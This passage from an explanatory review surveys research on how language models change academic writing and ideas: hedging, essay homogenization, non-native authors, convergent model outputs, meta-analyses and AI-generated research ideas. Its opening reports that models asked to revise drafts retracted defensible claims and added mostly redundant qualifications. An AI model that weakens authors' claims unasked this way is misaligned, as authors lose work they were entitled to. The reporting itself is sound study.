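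The added qualifications were less useful than the retractions. The students examined 60 qualifications, mostly from GPT-6 Astra, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong. Four other PhD students found the model's defensive revisions harder to read than its polished ones and rated the authors as less certain (3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4). Four readers are too few for a general conclusion, but one would expect many disclaimers to have these effects.

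Repeated revision made things worse. In another test, each model reviewed a paragraph, revised it to meet its own criticisms, and then repeated both steps. After one round, three recent GPT models had retracted 11–25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. One revision changed the authors' claim that a network "has better stability properties" into a statement that they did not claim this. Many authors now have a model criticize a draft before they submit it. If they also let the model make the corrections, they may retract claims they could have defended.

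Published abstracts contain fewer hedges than they used to. According to *SciZoom* (2026), an analysis of machine-learning papers, words such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use, a drop of 22.8%. The decline appeared at both NeurIPS and ICLR, the two conferences analysed separately. Models removing hedges could explain the decline, but authors may also have become bolder for other reasons, such as fiercer competition for places at conferences. If many authors now ask the latest GPT models to prepare their papers for review, hedging could rise again.

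### Evidence, structure and grades

Editing can also change how an author supports a claim. In Abdulhai and colleagues' first study, people who wrote without a model drew more on personal experience, while heavy users relied more on statistics and expert opinion. This shift would often improve a research paper, but the study's instructions did not allow participants to look anything up, so many of the statistics probably came from the model. An author who accepts a statistic this way may be unable to defend the argument it supports, even though the argument looks stronger.

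The comparison has the same weakness as the one for neutrality, because heavy users chose to rely on the model. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* by having GPT-5 mini revise all 1,375 student essays in a collection. The essays were about car-free cities or the US electoral college. The model revised each essay three times, following separate requests to improve it, to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments, and to rewrite it in the model's own way. A larger model, GPT-5, scored all the versions.

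| Measure | Student's essay | Improve | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–6) | 2.69 | 4.55 | 4.23 | 4.74 |
| Logical connections (1–5) | 2.64 | 4.09 | 3.99 | 4.15 |
| Depth of argument (1–5) | 2.13 | 3.04 | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Range of viewpoints (1–5) | 1.62 | 1.97 | 3.43 | 2.07 |
| Change in variance of logical connections | – | −78% | −68% | −69% |
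| Change in variance of depth | – | −47% | +89% | −52% |

Every editing request raised the essays' scores, but the essays also became much more alike in how they connected their points. With the simple request to improve, the weakest third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 for logical connections and the strongest third from 3.49 to 4.12, which narrowed the gap between them from 1.40 points to 0.05. Teachers could no longer use this measure to tell which students could build an argument.

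The essays became more alike in some respects and more varied in others. The range of viewpoints varied more from essay to essay after two of the three requests, and this variation hardly changed after the third. Depth of argument became more uniform when the model was asked simply to improve the essays, but more varied when it was asked to strengthen their arguments. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use a model and is not inevitable. Their results for depth support this, but logical connections became more uniform under all three requests.

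The more varied arguments may come from the model rather than the students. The request to add counterarguments didn't specify any, so the model had to supply them. A student who submitted the result would appear to have considered objections that may never have occurred to them.

The large gains in quality are also less certain than they look. GPT-5 scored the work of a smaller model from the same developer, and language models tend to give higher scores to text like their own. No students took part in the revisions, so nobody rejected bad suggestions.

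In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 college students to write an essay with no model, with up to three short answers from a model, or with unlimited use of one. Two consultants from a university writing centre gave the three groups average grades of 88.66%, 88.39% and 89.38%, respectively.

With eight students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect, so smaller gains or losses remain possible. The results differ from Inoshita and colleagues', possibly because these students wrote well without help, which left little room for improvement, and decided for themselves what to accept. The grade also included a mark for how human the essay sounded, which could have offset gains on other criteria.

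The students' attitudes to their essays differed more than their grades did. Five of the eight students with limited access to a model (62.5%) would have submitted the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access (25%). With so few students, the difference is less certain than the percentages suggest. Christenson and colleagues also found that students with unlimited access took longest, about 30 minutes on average, compared with 22.5 for those without a model.

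Model editing has a similar levelling effect on scientific abstracts and student essays. Da Silva and colleagues had models edit abstracts, then compared the half that had scored worse on each measure of writing with the half that had scored better. They conclude that the models "make bad abstracts average, and good abstracts worse". Some of this would be expected with any second measurement, because an abstract that scored unusually high partly by luck will tend to score lower next time. Still, an author who already writes well has less to gain and more to lose from a full rewrite.

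### Authors writing in a second language

Researchers who struggle with English have the most to gain from model editing. Most science is published in English, and authors who learned it later spend more time writing and often pay for editing. *Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025) cites earlier research showing that good language editing makes readers think better of a paper and improves its chances at conferences and leading journals. A model can do much of this editing for little or no money.

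To see whether this was narrowing the gap, they analysed 1.25 million abstracts from January 2018 to November 2024. They used GPT-4o to guess from authors' names whether each was a native English speaker, and a check of 100 authors suggested it was right about 90% of the time. By this classification, about two-thirds of the papers had only non-native authors.

Dalaman and colleagues measured the variety of each abstract's vocabulary by dividing the number of different words by the total. This ratio rose for everyone after ChatGPT appeared, but most for non-native authors. By November 2024, papers by native, non-native and mixed teams had about the same ratio.

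A varied vocabulary doesn't make an abstract clear, and the comparison can't show whether reviewers treated these authors more fairly. The abstracts also came to use longer words and sentences. Dalaman and colleagues regard this as greater sophistication, but it can make a text harder to read. Still, the direction of the change fits the view that models are removing a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of the research.

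This convergence may partly be the loss of variance that worries Sourati and colleagues. When weaker writers catch up with stronger ones, their texts necessarily become more alike. Whether that is a loss depends on what the differences conveyed. Readers may miss a careful author's distinction between two kinds of evidence, though few will miss awkward grammar.

Polishing can make an author's claim more accurate by removing ambiguity, but only if the edit keeps the meaning the author intended. Suppose a biologist writes, "The drug did not slow tumour growth because of inflammation." This could mean that inflammation stopped the drug from working, or that the drug did work, but not by affecting inflammation. The sentence alone doesn't show which meaning the biologist intended, so a model may choose the wrong one, and an author with limited English may not notice.

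Such authors can have a model explain its edits in their first language. It could list every place where it changed how certain a claim is, whom it covers or what causes what, and let the author decide on each change. Keeping the list separate from the polishing matters because, in Liao and colleagues' experiments, models that both checked and revised the claims added their own qualifications.

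## Why authors who share a model produce similar ideas

If a dozen laboratories studying similar tumour drugs ask the same chatbot to explain their results, it may suggest inflammation to most of them, even though none has seen the others' drafts. Each discussion section could be reasonable, but the field would have considered fewer explanations than if the authors had thought separately. How much a field loses depends on how strongly the model favours some answers and how many authors accept them.

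### How a model comes to favour a few answers

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next one, and the software draws from these at random, weighted by probability. So the same question can get different answers. But if most of the probability lies on continuations that lead to one idea, most of the answers will contain that idea.

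Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Another model recorded what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 85.1% of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor. If two writers each took one of those 617 answers at random, there would be about a 72% chance that both compared time to a river.

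Time is an extreme case, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just have learned the comparison from human writing.

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage could make it favour a few answers. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text, so common ideas start with high probabilities. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good answers. In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely.

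Preference training can reduce variety even when raters are almost evenly split. Suppose 52% prefer explanation A and 48% prefer B. A model trained only to satisfy as many raters as possible would give A every time. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its earlier version, so the real effect is weaker.

The programs that score answers during training may add to the problem. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers in *Artificial Hivemind*. Scoring programs matched human ratings less closely when people found the answers about equally good or disagreed about them. If a program wrongly scores one of several good answers above the rest, the model will learn to prefer that answer.

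*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared five pairs of small models, each with one model that had gone through preference training and one that had not. In one test, the models named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", while posing as 150 invented people with different ages, jobs and home towns. People chose many different colours for abstract words such as "fame", for which the models tended to choose gold. No model was as varied as people in this test, and the preference-trained models were generally less varied than their counterparts.

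Newer work suggests that the narrowing starts before preference training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) sampled answers to 100 open-ended requests after each stage of training. A model's answers to the same request were already very similar after instruction tuning alone, and preference training made them only slightly more similar.

Fortier and colleagues tried to teach a model unusual ideas during instruction tuning. One example compared time to a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon. The model did not learn this comparison and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. An example of a metaphor the model already tended to use had a much larger effect, raising that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. The researchers had to repeat an implausible metaphor five to seven times before the model began using it. They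 conclude that the model's usual metaphors come from pretraining, and that later training reveals and strengthens them.

Preference training may still make models more similar to each other. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed two of the same model families through training and measured the distance between the two families' answers, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity. It fell from 0.252 after instruction tuning to 0.172 after preference training. Fortier and colleagues had compared each model's answers only with other answers from the same model. Both results would make sense if pretraining made similar answers the most likely ones in both families, and preference training then made those answers more frequent.

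### The effective number of ideas

The loss to a group can be expressed as a single number. Suppose a question has n possible answers, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of writers who choose each. The chance that two writers drawn at random choose the same answer is the sum of the squared shares:

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

The effective number of ideas is 1 divided by this sum. If ten ideas are equally common, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the effective number is 10.

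Suppose a model gives one idea a probability of 0.5, another 0.2, and the other eight 0.0375 each. The squared probabilities sum to 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.011, or about 0.301, so the effective number is 3.3. The model can still produce all ten ideas, but two writers who each take its first answer will get the same idea about as often as if they had each picked at random from three.

In practice, only some writers will use the model. If half take the model's idea and half choose evenly among the ten, the most common idea has a share of 0.30, the second has 0.15, and the other eight have about 0.069 each, which gives 6.7 effective ideas.

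| Share of writers who take the model's idea | Chance that two writers agree | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10.0 |
| 25% | 11% | 8.9 |
| 50% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 75% | 21% | 4.7 |
| 100% | 30% | 3.3 |

The group lost only about one effective idea when the first quarter of its writers adopted the model, and two more when the next quarter did. Researchers in a field could therefore notice little change while a practice is new and much more once it is common.

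This example assumes that writers without a model choose each of the ten ideas equally often, which people rarely do. If most biologists already favoured inflammation as an explanation, a model that usually suggested it too would reduce variety less.

It also assumes that the model suggests no ideas that are new to the group. If all ten of its ideas were new, the effective number would rise from 10 to 13.3 when a quarter of the writers used it. The number would return to about 10 when half used it, and would fall to 3.3 only if everyone did. A model can therefore add variety to a field when few people use it, but reduce it when nearly everyone does.

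Researchers calculate the effective number in different ways. Schaeffer and colleagues use an entropy-based formula, which gives rare ideas more weight and would raise the model's 3.3 to 5.2. Even by this measure, the answers that committed to one metaphor for time contained only 1.86 effective ideas.

### Whether different companies' models have different ideas

A group could recover some variety if its members used models that favoured different ideas. If half the writers used the model in the example and the other half used one that favoured two other ideas just as strongly, the group would have 5.5 effective ideas instead of 3.3. If both models favoured the same ideas, it would still have 3.3.

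Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users to test how similar their answers were. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising". Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

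The similarity scores are harder to interpret than these examples. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes 0.8 look very high, but Jiang and colleagues note that this comparison only gives a sense of the scale. For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Two answers can therefore score above 0.7 mainly because they respond to the same request in a similar style. But answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did, so some of the convergence is real.

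Neither team had human answers to compare with the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that a model had written most of the submissions.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared 22 models with 102 people on three standard creativity tests, which asked for unusual uses of objects such as a fork, chains of associated words, and ten nouns as unrelated as possible. Models did as well as people or better on the usual scores for individual creativity, but their answers were much more like one another than people's were, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. Because the answers were short and had a fixed format, a shared writing style is less likely to explain the result. If some participants secretly used a chatbot, the true difference between models and people would be even larger.

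Those tests are very different from research, and the models are now old, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers from 23 models in 13 languages with people's answers to the same requests. When the researchers plotted the answers by meaning, the models' answers formed dense clusters, while people's answers were spread thinly over the same area.

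Qiu and colleagues explain why readers may not notice the overlap. They had 18 models answer the same open-ended requests, and compared the distance between two answers from different models with two other distances: the distance between two answers from one model, and the distance between two answers drawn at random from all requests and models. Their score is

N = (random − different models) / (random − same model).

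N measures how close answers from different models are, on a scale from 0, where they are as far apart as random pairs, to 1, where they are as close as answers from asking the same model twice. For overall meaning, the distance was 0.895 between random pairs, 0.176 between different models and 0.101 between answers from the same model, so N was 0.719/0.794, or 0.91. N was only 0.34 for exact wording and about 0.1 for the way answers open and close.

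The models made similar points in different words. Two biologists who used different companies' models might give the same explanation in their discussion sections, but software that looks for copied phrases wouldn't detect the similarity.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models were asked to invent unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest releases to below 0.40 among the latest. For real users' requests, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to 0.32.

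Qiu and colleagues found a similar trend with the same kind of measure. The distance in overall meaning between answers from five developers' models shrank by 10% from 2024 to 2026. But the distance grew by 9.6% when they matched the answers sentence by sentence, and the wording also became slightly more varied. In a test with 90 pairs of answers, the sentence measure correlated more strongly with people's judgements of similar meaning (0.61) than whole-answer embeddings did (0.42).

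It is doubtful that different companies' models are converging on the same specific points, even if they cover the same broad themes. There is clearer evidence that each model is repeating itself more. From 2024 to 2026, answers from the same model became more similar on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. This would most affect authors who all use one popular chatbot. Qiu and colleagues mostly tested small models, so the largest ones may behave differently.

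### Asking for something more original

An author who knows about this tendency might tell the model to be more original. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five such instructions, such as asking the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, or to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it. The most effective instructions reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

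*IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts designed to stop models from fixating on obvious ideas, also found that individual ideas became more novel but different models still produced similar ones. For instance, many of the solutions relied on digital technology.

Raising a model's temperature makes it choose words more randomly. In Wenger and Kenett's experiments, this made the answers more varied, but they soon turned into gibberish (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*).

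Asking for several ideas at once looks more promising. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, the models compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in answers that offered more than one metaphor. So the models can produce rarer ideas, but an author who asks for one explanation will seldom see them. A biologist could ask for ten explanations of the smaller tumours and check each against the data, though this would do little for the field if every biologist then chose the first one on the list.

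### Experiments with groups of writers

When models give people similar answers, their texts become more alike only if they keep what the models give them. Researchers have tested this by comparing people who wrote with a model to people who wrote alone.

In one of the earliest experiments, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), people wrote argumentative essays with GPT-3, with InstructGPT, or without a model. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Essays by different authors became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. This fits the view that later training narrows the range of a model's answers, but the experiment can't separate the effect of preference training from that of learning to follow instructions, since InstructGPT had done both.

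Padmakumar and He traced the loss of variety mainly to the sentences that InstructGPT supplied. The text participants wrote themselves was no less varied. Bhat and colleagues' finding is less reassuring, because people with an opinionated assistant took up its topics in their own words. But that assistant had instructions to argue for one side, which would have made its influence stronger and easier to detect.

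Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some writers story ideas from a model and had them write the short stories themselves. Readers found these stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable than stories written without the model's ideas, and less creative writers gained the most. But they were also more similar to one another. Sharing a model as a source of ideas can therefore make work more similar even when people write every sentence themselves.

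Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves the group worse off. Biologists would be in the same position if reviewers preferred papers with a model's explanation, because no biologist would gain by being the only one to stop using it.

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found the same pattern in brainstorming. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), people who used ChatGPT produced ideas that were more similar in meaning to one another than the ideas of people who worked without it. The same paper describes Moon, Green and Kushlev's comparison of human essays with essays written by GPT-4 alone. The human essays added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as the GPT-4 essays did. This suggests what a field might lose if authors published a model's text unchanged, the most extreme form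 of ghostwriting.

All these experiments used now-obsolete models, and none of the writers had a career at stake. College application essays come closer to real conditions, because applicants have strong reasons to write about themselves and to hide any use of a model. *Impersonal Statements* compares essays by 83,160 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but had more similar ideas and themes. The change was larger among applicants from outside the cultural mainstream.

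A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other reasons for applicants to choose different themes, and it doesn't identify who used a model. Still, laziness or copying can't easily explain why the words became more varied while the ideas became less varied, and the pattern resembles what Qiu and colleagues found in the models themselves. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon and colleagues, examines the same hypothesis with essays by 372,793 applicants. Moon's team includes all three researchers who wrote the GPT-4 comparison.

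### Why two meta-analyses give different answers

Two teams have combined the results of such experiments, and both conclude that using a model makes people's work more alike, but their estimates of the effect differ greatly. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports a large drop in diversity of 0.86 standard deviations. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) reports only a small effect, which the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts at 0.33 standard deviations.

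If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.86 means that the average text written with a model is more like the others than about 81% of unaided texts are. For an effect of 0.33, the figure is about 63%.

| | Holzner and colleagues | de Rooij and Biskjaer |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of similarity or diversity | 4 | 19 |
| Effects combined | 6 | 61 |
| Period covered | Up to May 2025 | 2022 to early 2026 |
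| Average effect, in standard deviations | 0.86 | 0.33 |

Much of the gap probably comes from the small number of studies in the earlier analysis. With only six effects, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33, so the true average could be only a little above 0.33. Removing a single outlying result also lowers Holzner and colleagues' estimate from 0.86 to 0.66.

One of the four studies, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, may not belong in the comparison. Its title suggests that it compared people's stories with stories by models, and Holzner and colleagues also use it in their analysis of people against models. Stories that a model writes alone would probably differ less from one another than stories people write with a model's help, so including them would exaggerate the effect.

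De Rooij and Biskjaer also included kinds of work in which the effect is smaller. They found less convergence when people listed uses for a paperclip than when they had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. Their analysis covers both laboratory experiments and real-world comparisons, and Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was small in the real-world comparisons. An average over such a mixture can easily be lower than one over a few experiments on stories and business ideas.

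Measuring effects in standard deviations may add to the difference. Suppose a model raises the average similarity of texts by 0.05 in each of two experiments. If the similarity scores of unaided texts have a standard deviation of 0.06 in the first experiment and 0.15 in the second, the effect is 0.83 in the first and 0.33 in the second. The standard deviation depends on the task and on whether researchers score single texts or pairs.

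The smaller estimate better describes the average experiment because it rests on far more evidence. But it may be too low for science, because explaining a set of results is a defined problem with a limited number of possible answers, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found the most convergence on tasks of that kind.

Holzner and colleagues report a larger drop, of 1.26 standard deviations, among academic participants. This figure seems to rest on only two effects, so it is weak evidence about researchers in general. One effect comes from the short-story study. The other comes from the only one of the four studies that deals with research, an experiment in which 310 academics developed research proposals with or without ideas from GPT-4.

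Neither average measures how many ideas a group has lost. Similarity could rise because a few writers chose identical ideas or because everyone's texts became slightly more alike. In the first case, some of the biologists' explanations would have disappeared, while in the second they might only have discussed the same explanations in more similar terms. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to label the idea in each text and count the different ideas, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with metaphors.

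### Whether the similarity lasts

De Rooij and Biskjaer looked at the studies that gave people a new creative task after they had stopped using a model. These people's work remained more alike than that of people who had never used one, which suggests that the similarity doesn't come only from text the model supplied. Few studies included such a task, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

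They compare the effect to fixation, in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of something different. Fixation could last because people remember particular ideas, so the biologist might propose inflammation again in the next paper on the same drug. It could also last because people learn a general approach to such questions and apply it to a different drug. The participants had moved on to new tasks, which is some evidence for a general approach, but people can also reuse a remembered idea in a new task.

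Other evidence for a lasting effect is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who had adopted a model's text covered fewer perspectives when they wrote alone soon afterwards. But that result is about the range within each essay, and narrow essays can still differ from one another. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as usual even while they were using the model, which makes a strong lasting effect less likely, at least after a single session.

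Researchers use models for months on the same subject, so short experiments can't show whether they form habits over that time. A longer experiment could have half of a group of scientists use a model to interpret results, then several weeks later ask the whole group to interpret unfamiliar results without one. If the explanations from the former users still overlapped more than those from the others, the cause would probably be habit, since no model had drafted any of the explanations.

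## Whether the author or the model supplies the idea

If texts become alike because authors take their ideas from the same model, an author could avoid much of this similarity by having the idea first and asking the model only for help expressing it. An experiment with metaphors compares these two ways of working.

### Metaphors from 644 writers

Dong and Yakura (2026) recruited 318 native English speakers and 326 people with another first language for *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. Each person wrote metaphors for four experiences: their most boring class, the most disgusting thing they had eaten or drunk, the worst film or show they had seen, and the messiest room they had lived in. Every answer had the form "It feels like … This is because …".

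One group wrote without AI. In the ideation group, people first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o and could use, change or ignore them. In the refinement group, people wrote their own metaphor, and GPT-4o then offered five explanations for it.

To measure how varied each group's ideas were, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each metaphor's embedding and the average embedding of the group's other metaphors about the same experience. Higher similarity means less varied ideas.

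| Writers | No AI | Model suggests metaphors | Model suggests only explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The pool became less varied when the model supplied the metaphors. When people supplied them, the pool was about as varied as it was without AI, and the small difference could be due to chance.

But these scores cover only the metaphors, which the refinement group had written before the model offered any help. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, the refinement group's texts were also more alike than those written without AI, and no more varied than the ideation group's. They attribute this to a shared style of expression. The texts could also be alike in content, because the model often supplied the reasons given in the explanations.

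The refinement group therefore used the model in a riskier way than polishing. They were like a biologist who reports that tumours shrank and then asks a model why, in which case the explanation might not be the biologist's own even though the finding is.

Writers also had an incentive to take the model's ideas. A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing how they were written. Native speakers scored 4.8 points higher for novelty and surprise when the model suggested metaphors, and 2.9 points higher when it suggested explanations. Non-native speakers showed no detectable gain in novelty from either kind of suggestion, but the model's metaphors raised their scores for aptness and explanation.

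The results on second-language writers are weaker. Without AI, non-native speakers produced a more varied pool than native speakers did. This advantage was still visible in the refinement group but too small to detect in the ideation group. But the change in the advantage was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model's ideas removed it.

In the two AI groups, 84 of 228 non-native speakers chose to work in their first language and have the model translate the result. Their metaphors had an average similarity of 0.421, compared with 0.427 for non-native speakers who worked in English and 0.442 for native speakers. The trend across the three groups was significant, but most of it reflects the difference between native and non-native speakers. The result is also less certain because the writers were not assigned a language at random and the researchers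 chose the trend test after the fact. Thinking in one's first language and translating late is easy for a researcher to try, but so far there is little evidence that it keeps ideas more varied.

### One assistant or two

Many authors write their own text and ask a model for comments on it. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such comments make ideas more alike, and whether a second assistant changes the result. Participants spent about five minutes on each of two essays, one creative and one argumentative, on questions such as what students should learn at school.

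Some writers had no AI, and some had one general assistant, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. The rest had both models at once, in different roles. For the argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. For the creative essay, one focused on imagination and voice, and the other on structure and craft.

The researchers recruited 419 people, of whom 247 passed an attention check and wrote two usable essays. A model then extracted three to five key points from each essay. The average similarity of these points was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

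The increase with one assistant is small but statistically significant. It occurred even though the assistants had instructions to offer suggestions rather than solutions, in messages of no more than 50 words. One participant who asked for help organizing the benefits of following the news still received a list of arguments.

The result for two assistants is less certain. People who used two had ideas about as varied as those of people without AI, but the difference from the one-assistant group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). Kumar and colleagues also changed the number of models and their roles at the same time, so one model playing both roles might have worked as well, and two models without roles might have been no better than one. One assistant raised essay scores by 0.33 points on a five-point scale and two raised them by 0.23, but people with two more often felt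 overwhelmed or confused.

### Expert trials of research ideas

A research idea has to be new and has to work when someone tries it. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 natural language processing researchers each write a proposal on one of seven topics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. To hide who wrote each proposal, the three had a model rewrite them all in one style, and one of the three checked that the human proposals kept their content.

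Seventy-nine experts then reviewed the proposals. On a ten-point scale, they gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had only ten days, and 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the researchers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of their past ideas, so the study compared the model's ideas with their typical work and not their best.

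The model's ideas were also highly repetitive. The system generated 4,000 for each topic and discarded any whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8, which left about 200. The prompt had listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. People asked for 4,000 ideas on one topic would repeat themselves too, so this doesn't show that models are more repetitive than people. But with this much repetition, a model's ideas can be rated highly for novelty even if it gives many authors the same one.

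In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 experts each carry out a randomly assigned idea, 24 from the model and 19 from researchers. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust experimental details but not the central method. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where each idea had come from.

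| Average score (1–10) | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the researchers' on all four measures. The researchers' ideas ended up scoring higher, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance.

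Researchers ordinarily improve an idea as they test it, but the rules of this trial didn't allow them to make such improvements, so it may understate what a researcher could make of a model's suggestion. But an author who accepts a model's explanation while writing a discussion section usually doesn't spend 100 hours testing it. That author is relying on the kind of first impression that proved too favourable in the trial.

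### What newer models propose

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared ideas from nine models newer than the long-obsolete Claude 3.5 Sonnet with those in 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it. They gave each model the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked for a new idea. Another model then labelled every idea by type of research gap and type of method.

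The models presented the gap as a lack of connection between existing lines of work in 47–64% of their ideas, compared with 12% of the published ones. Given papers on the tumour drug and on inflammation, a model would tend to suggest a framework that integrates the two. The human ideas more often proposed a specific change, such as replacing one faulty component.

Of seven possible types of gap, the published papers used the equivalent of 6.1 and the models only 2.9 to 4.4, according to the entropy-based formula for the effective number of ideas.

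The task may explain part of this difference. The models were asked to find gaps across a handful of papers, which encourages answers that connect those papers, and the human authors were not given that request. Their ideas had also survived months of work and peer review, while the models answered once. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with other wordings, but those prompts still began with the same small set of papers.

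Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models much more freedom. Their AI agents searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers then checked how many features of 2026 papers also appeared in the proposals. By this measure, the proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another.

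The AI proposals often addressed the same problem as a published paper but chose a different solution. For example, some large AI models contain many "experts", only a few of which work on each piece of text, and loading the right ones takes time. One research team retrained the model to reuse experts it had recently loaded. An AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which experts the model would need next.

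Eleven reviewers assessed 192 proposals and papers to test whether AI proposals that matched no published paper were good ideas that everyone had missed. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the chance of success at 71 for the human papers, 54 for AI proposals that matched a paper, and 47 for those that matched none. The reviewers correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, which may have lowered these proposals' scores.

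Matching is also a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, matched the largest number of human ideas but received the lowest ratings. None of the six models was among the strongest available, so the results are weak evidence of what the best ones can do.

### Papers whose authors credit AI with the idea

In the usual form of ghostwriting, a researcher has the idea and a model writes the text. For *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, posted on 23 November 2026, a model had the idea and Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote the text. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network at the lowest total cost, such as the cables that join a group of towns. The algorithm finds it without making random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm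 for decades.

The paper's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention", according to a passage from it that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted in a November 2026 blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three researchers credit themselves with verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

Two other papers from the same month describe different roles for AI. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the spanning-tree result, credits AI models with help on some proofs and on the drafting. *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026) lists two models that checked the results and helped to draft, edit and typeset the text. A note acknowledging only "AI assistance" would be accurate for all three papers, but readers couldn't tell from it who had the idea.

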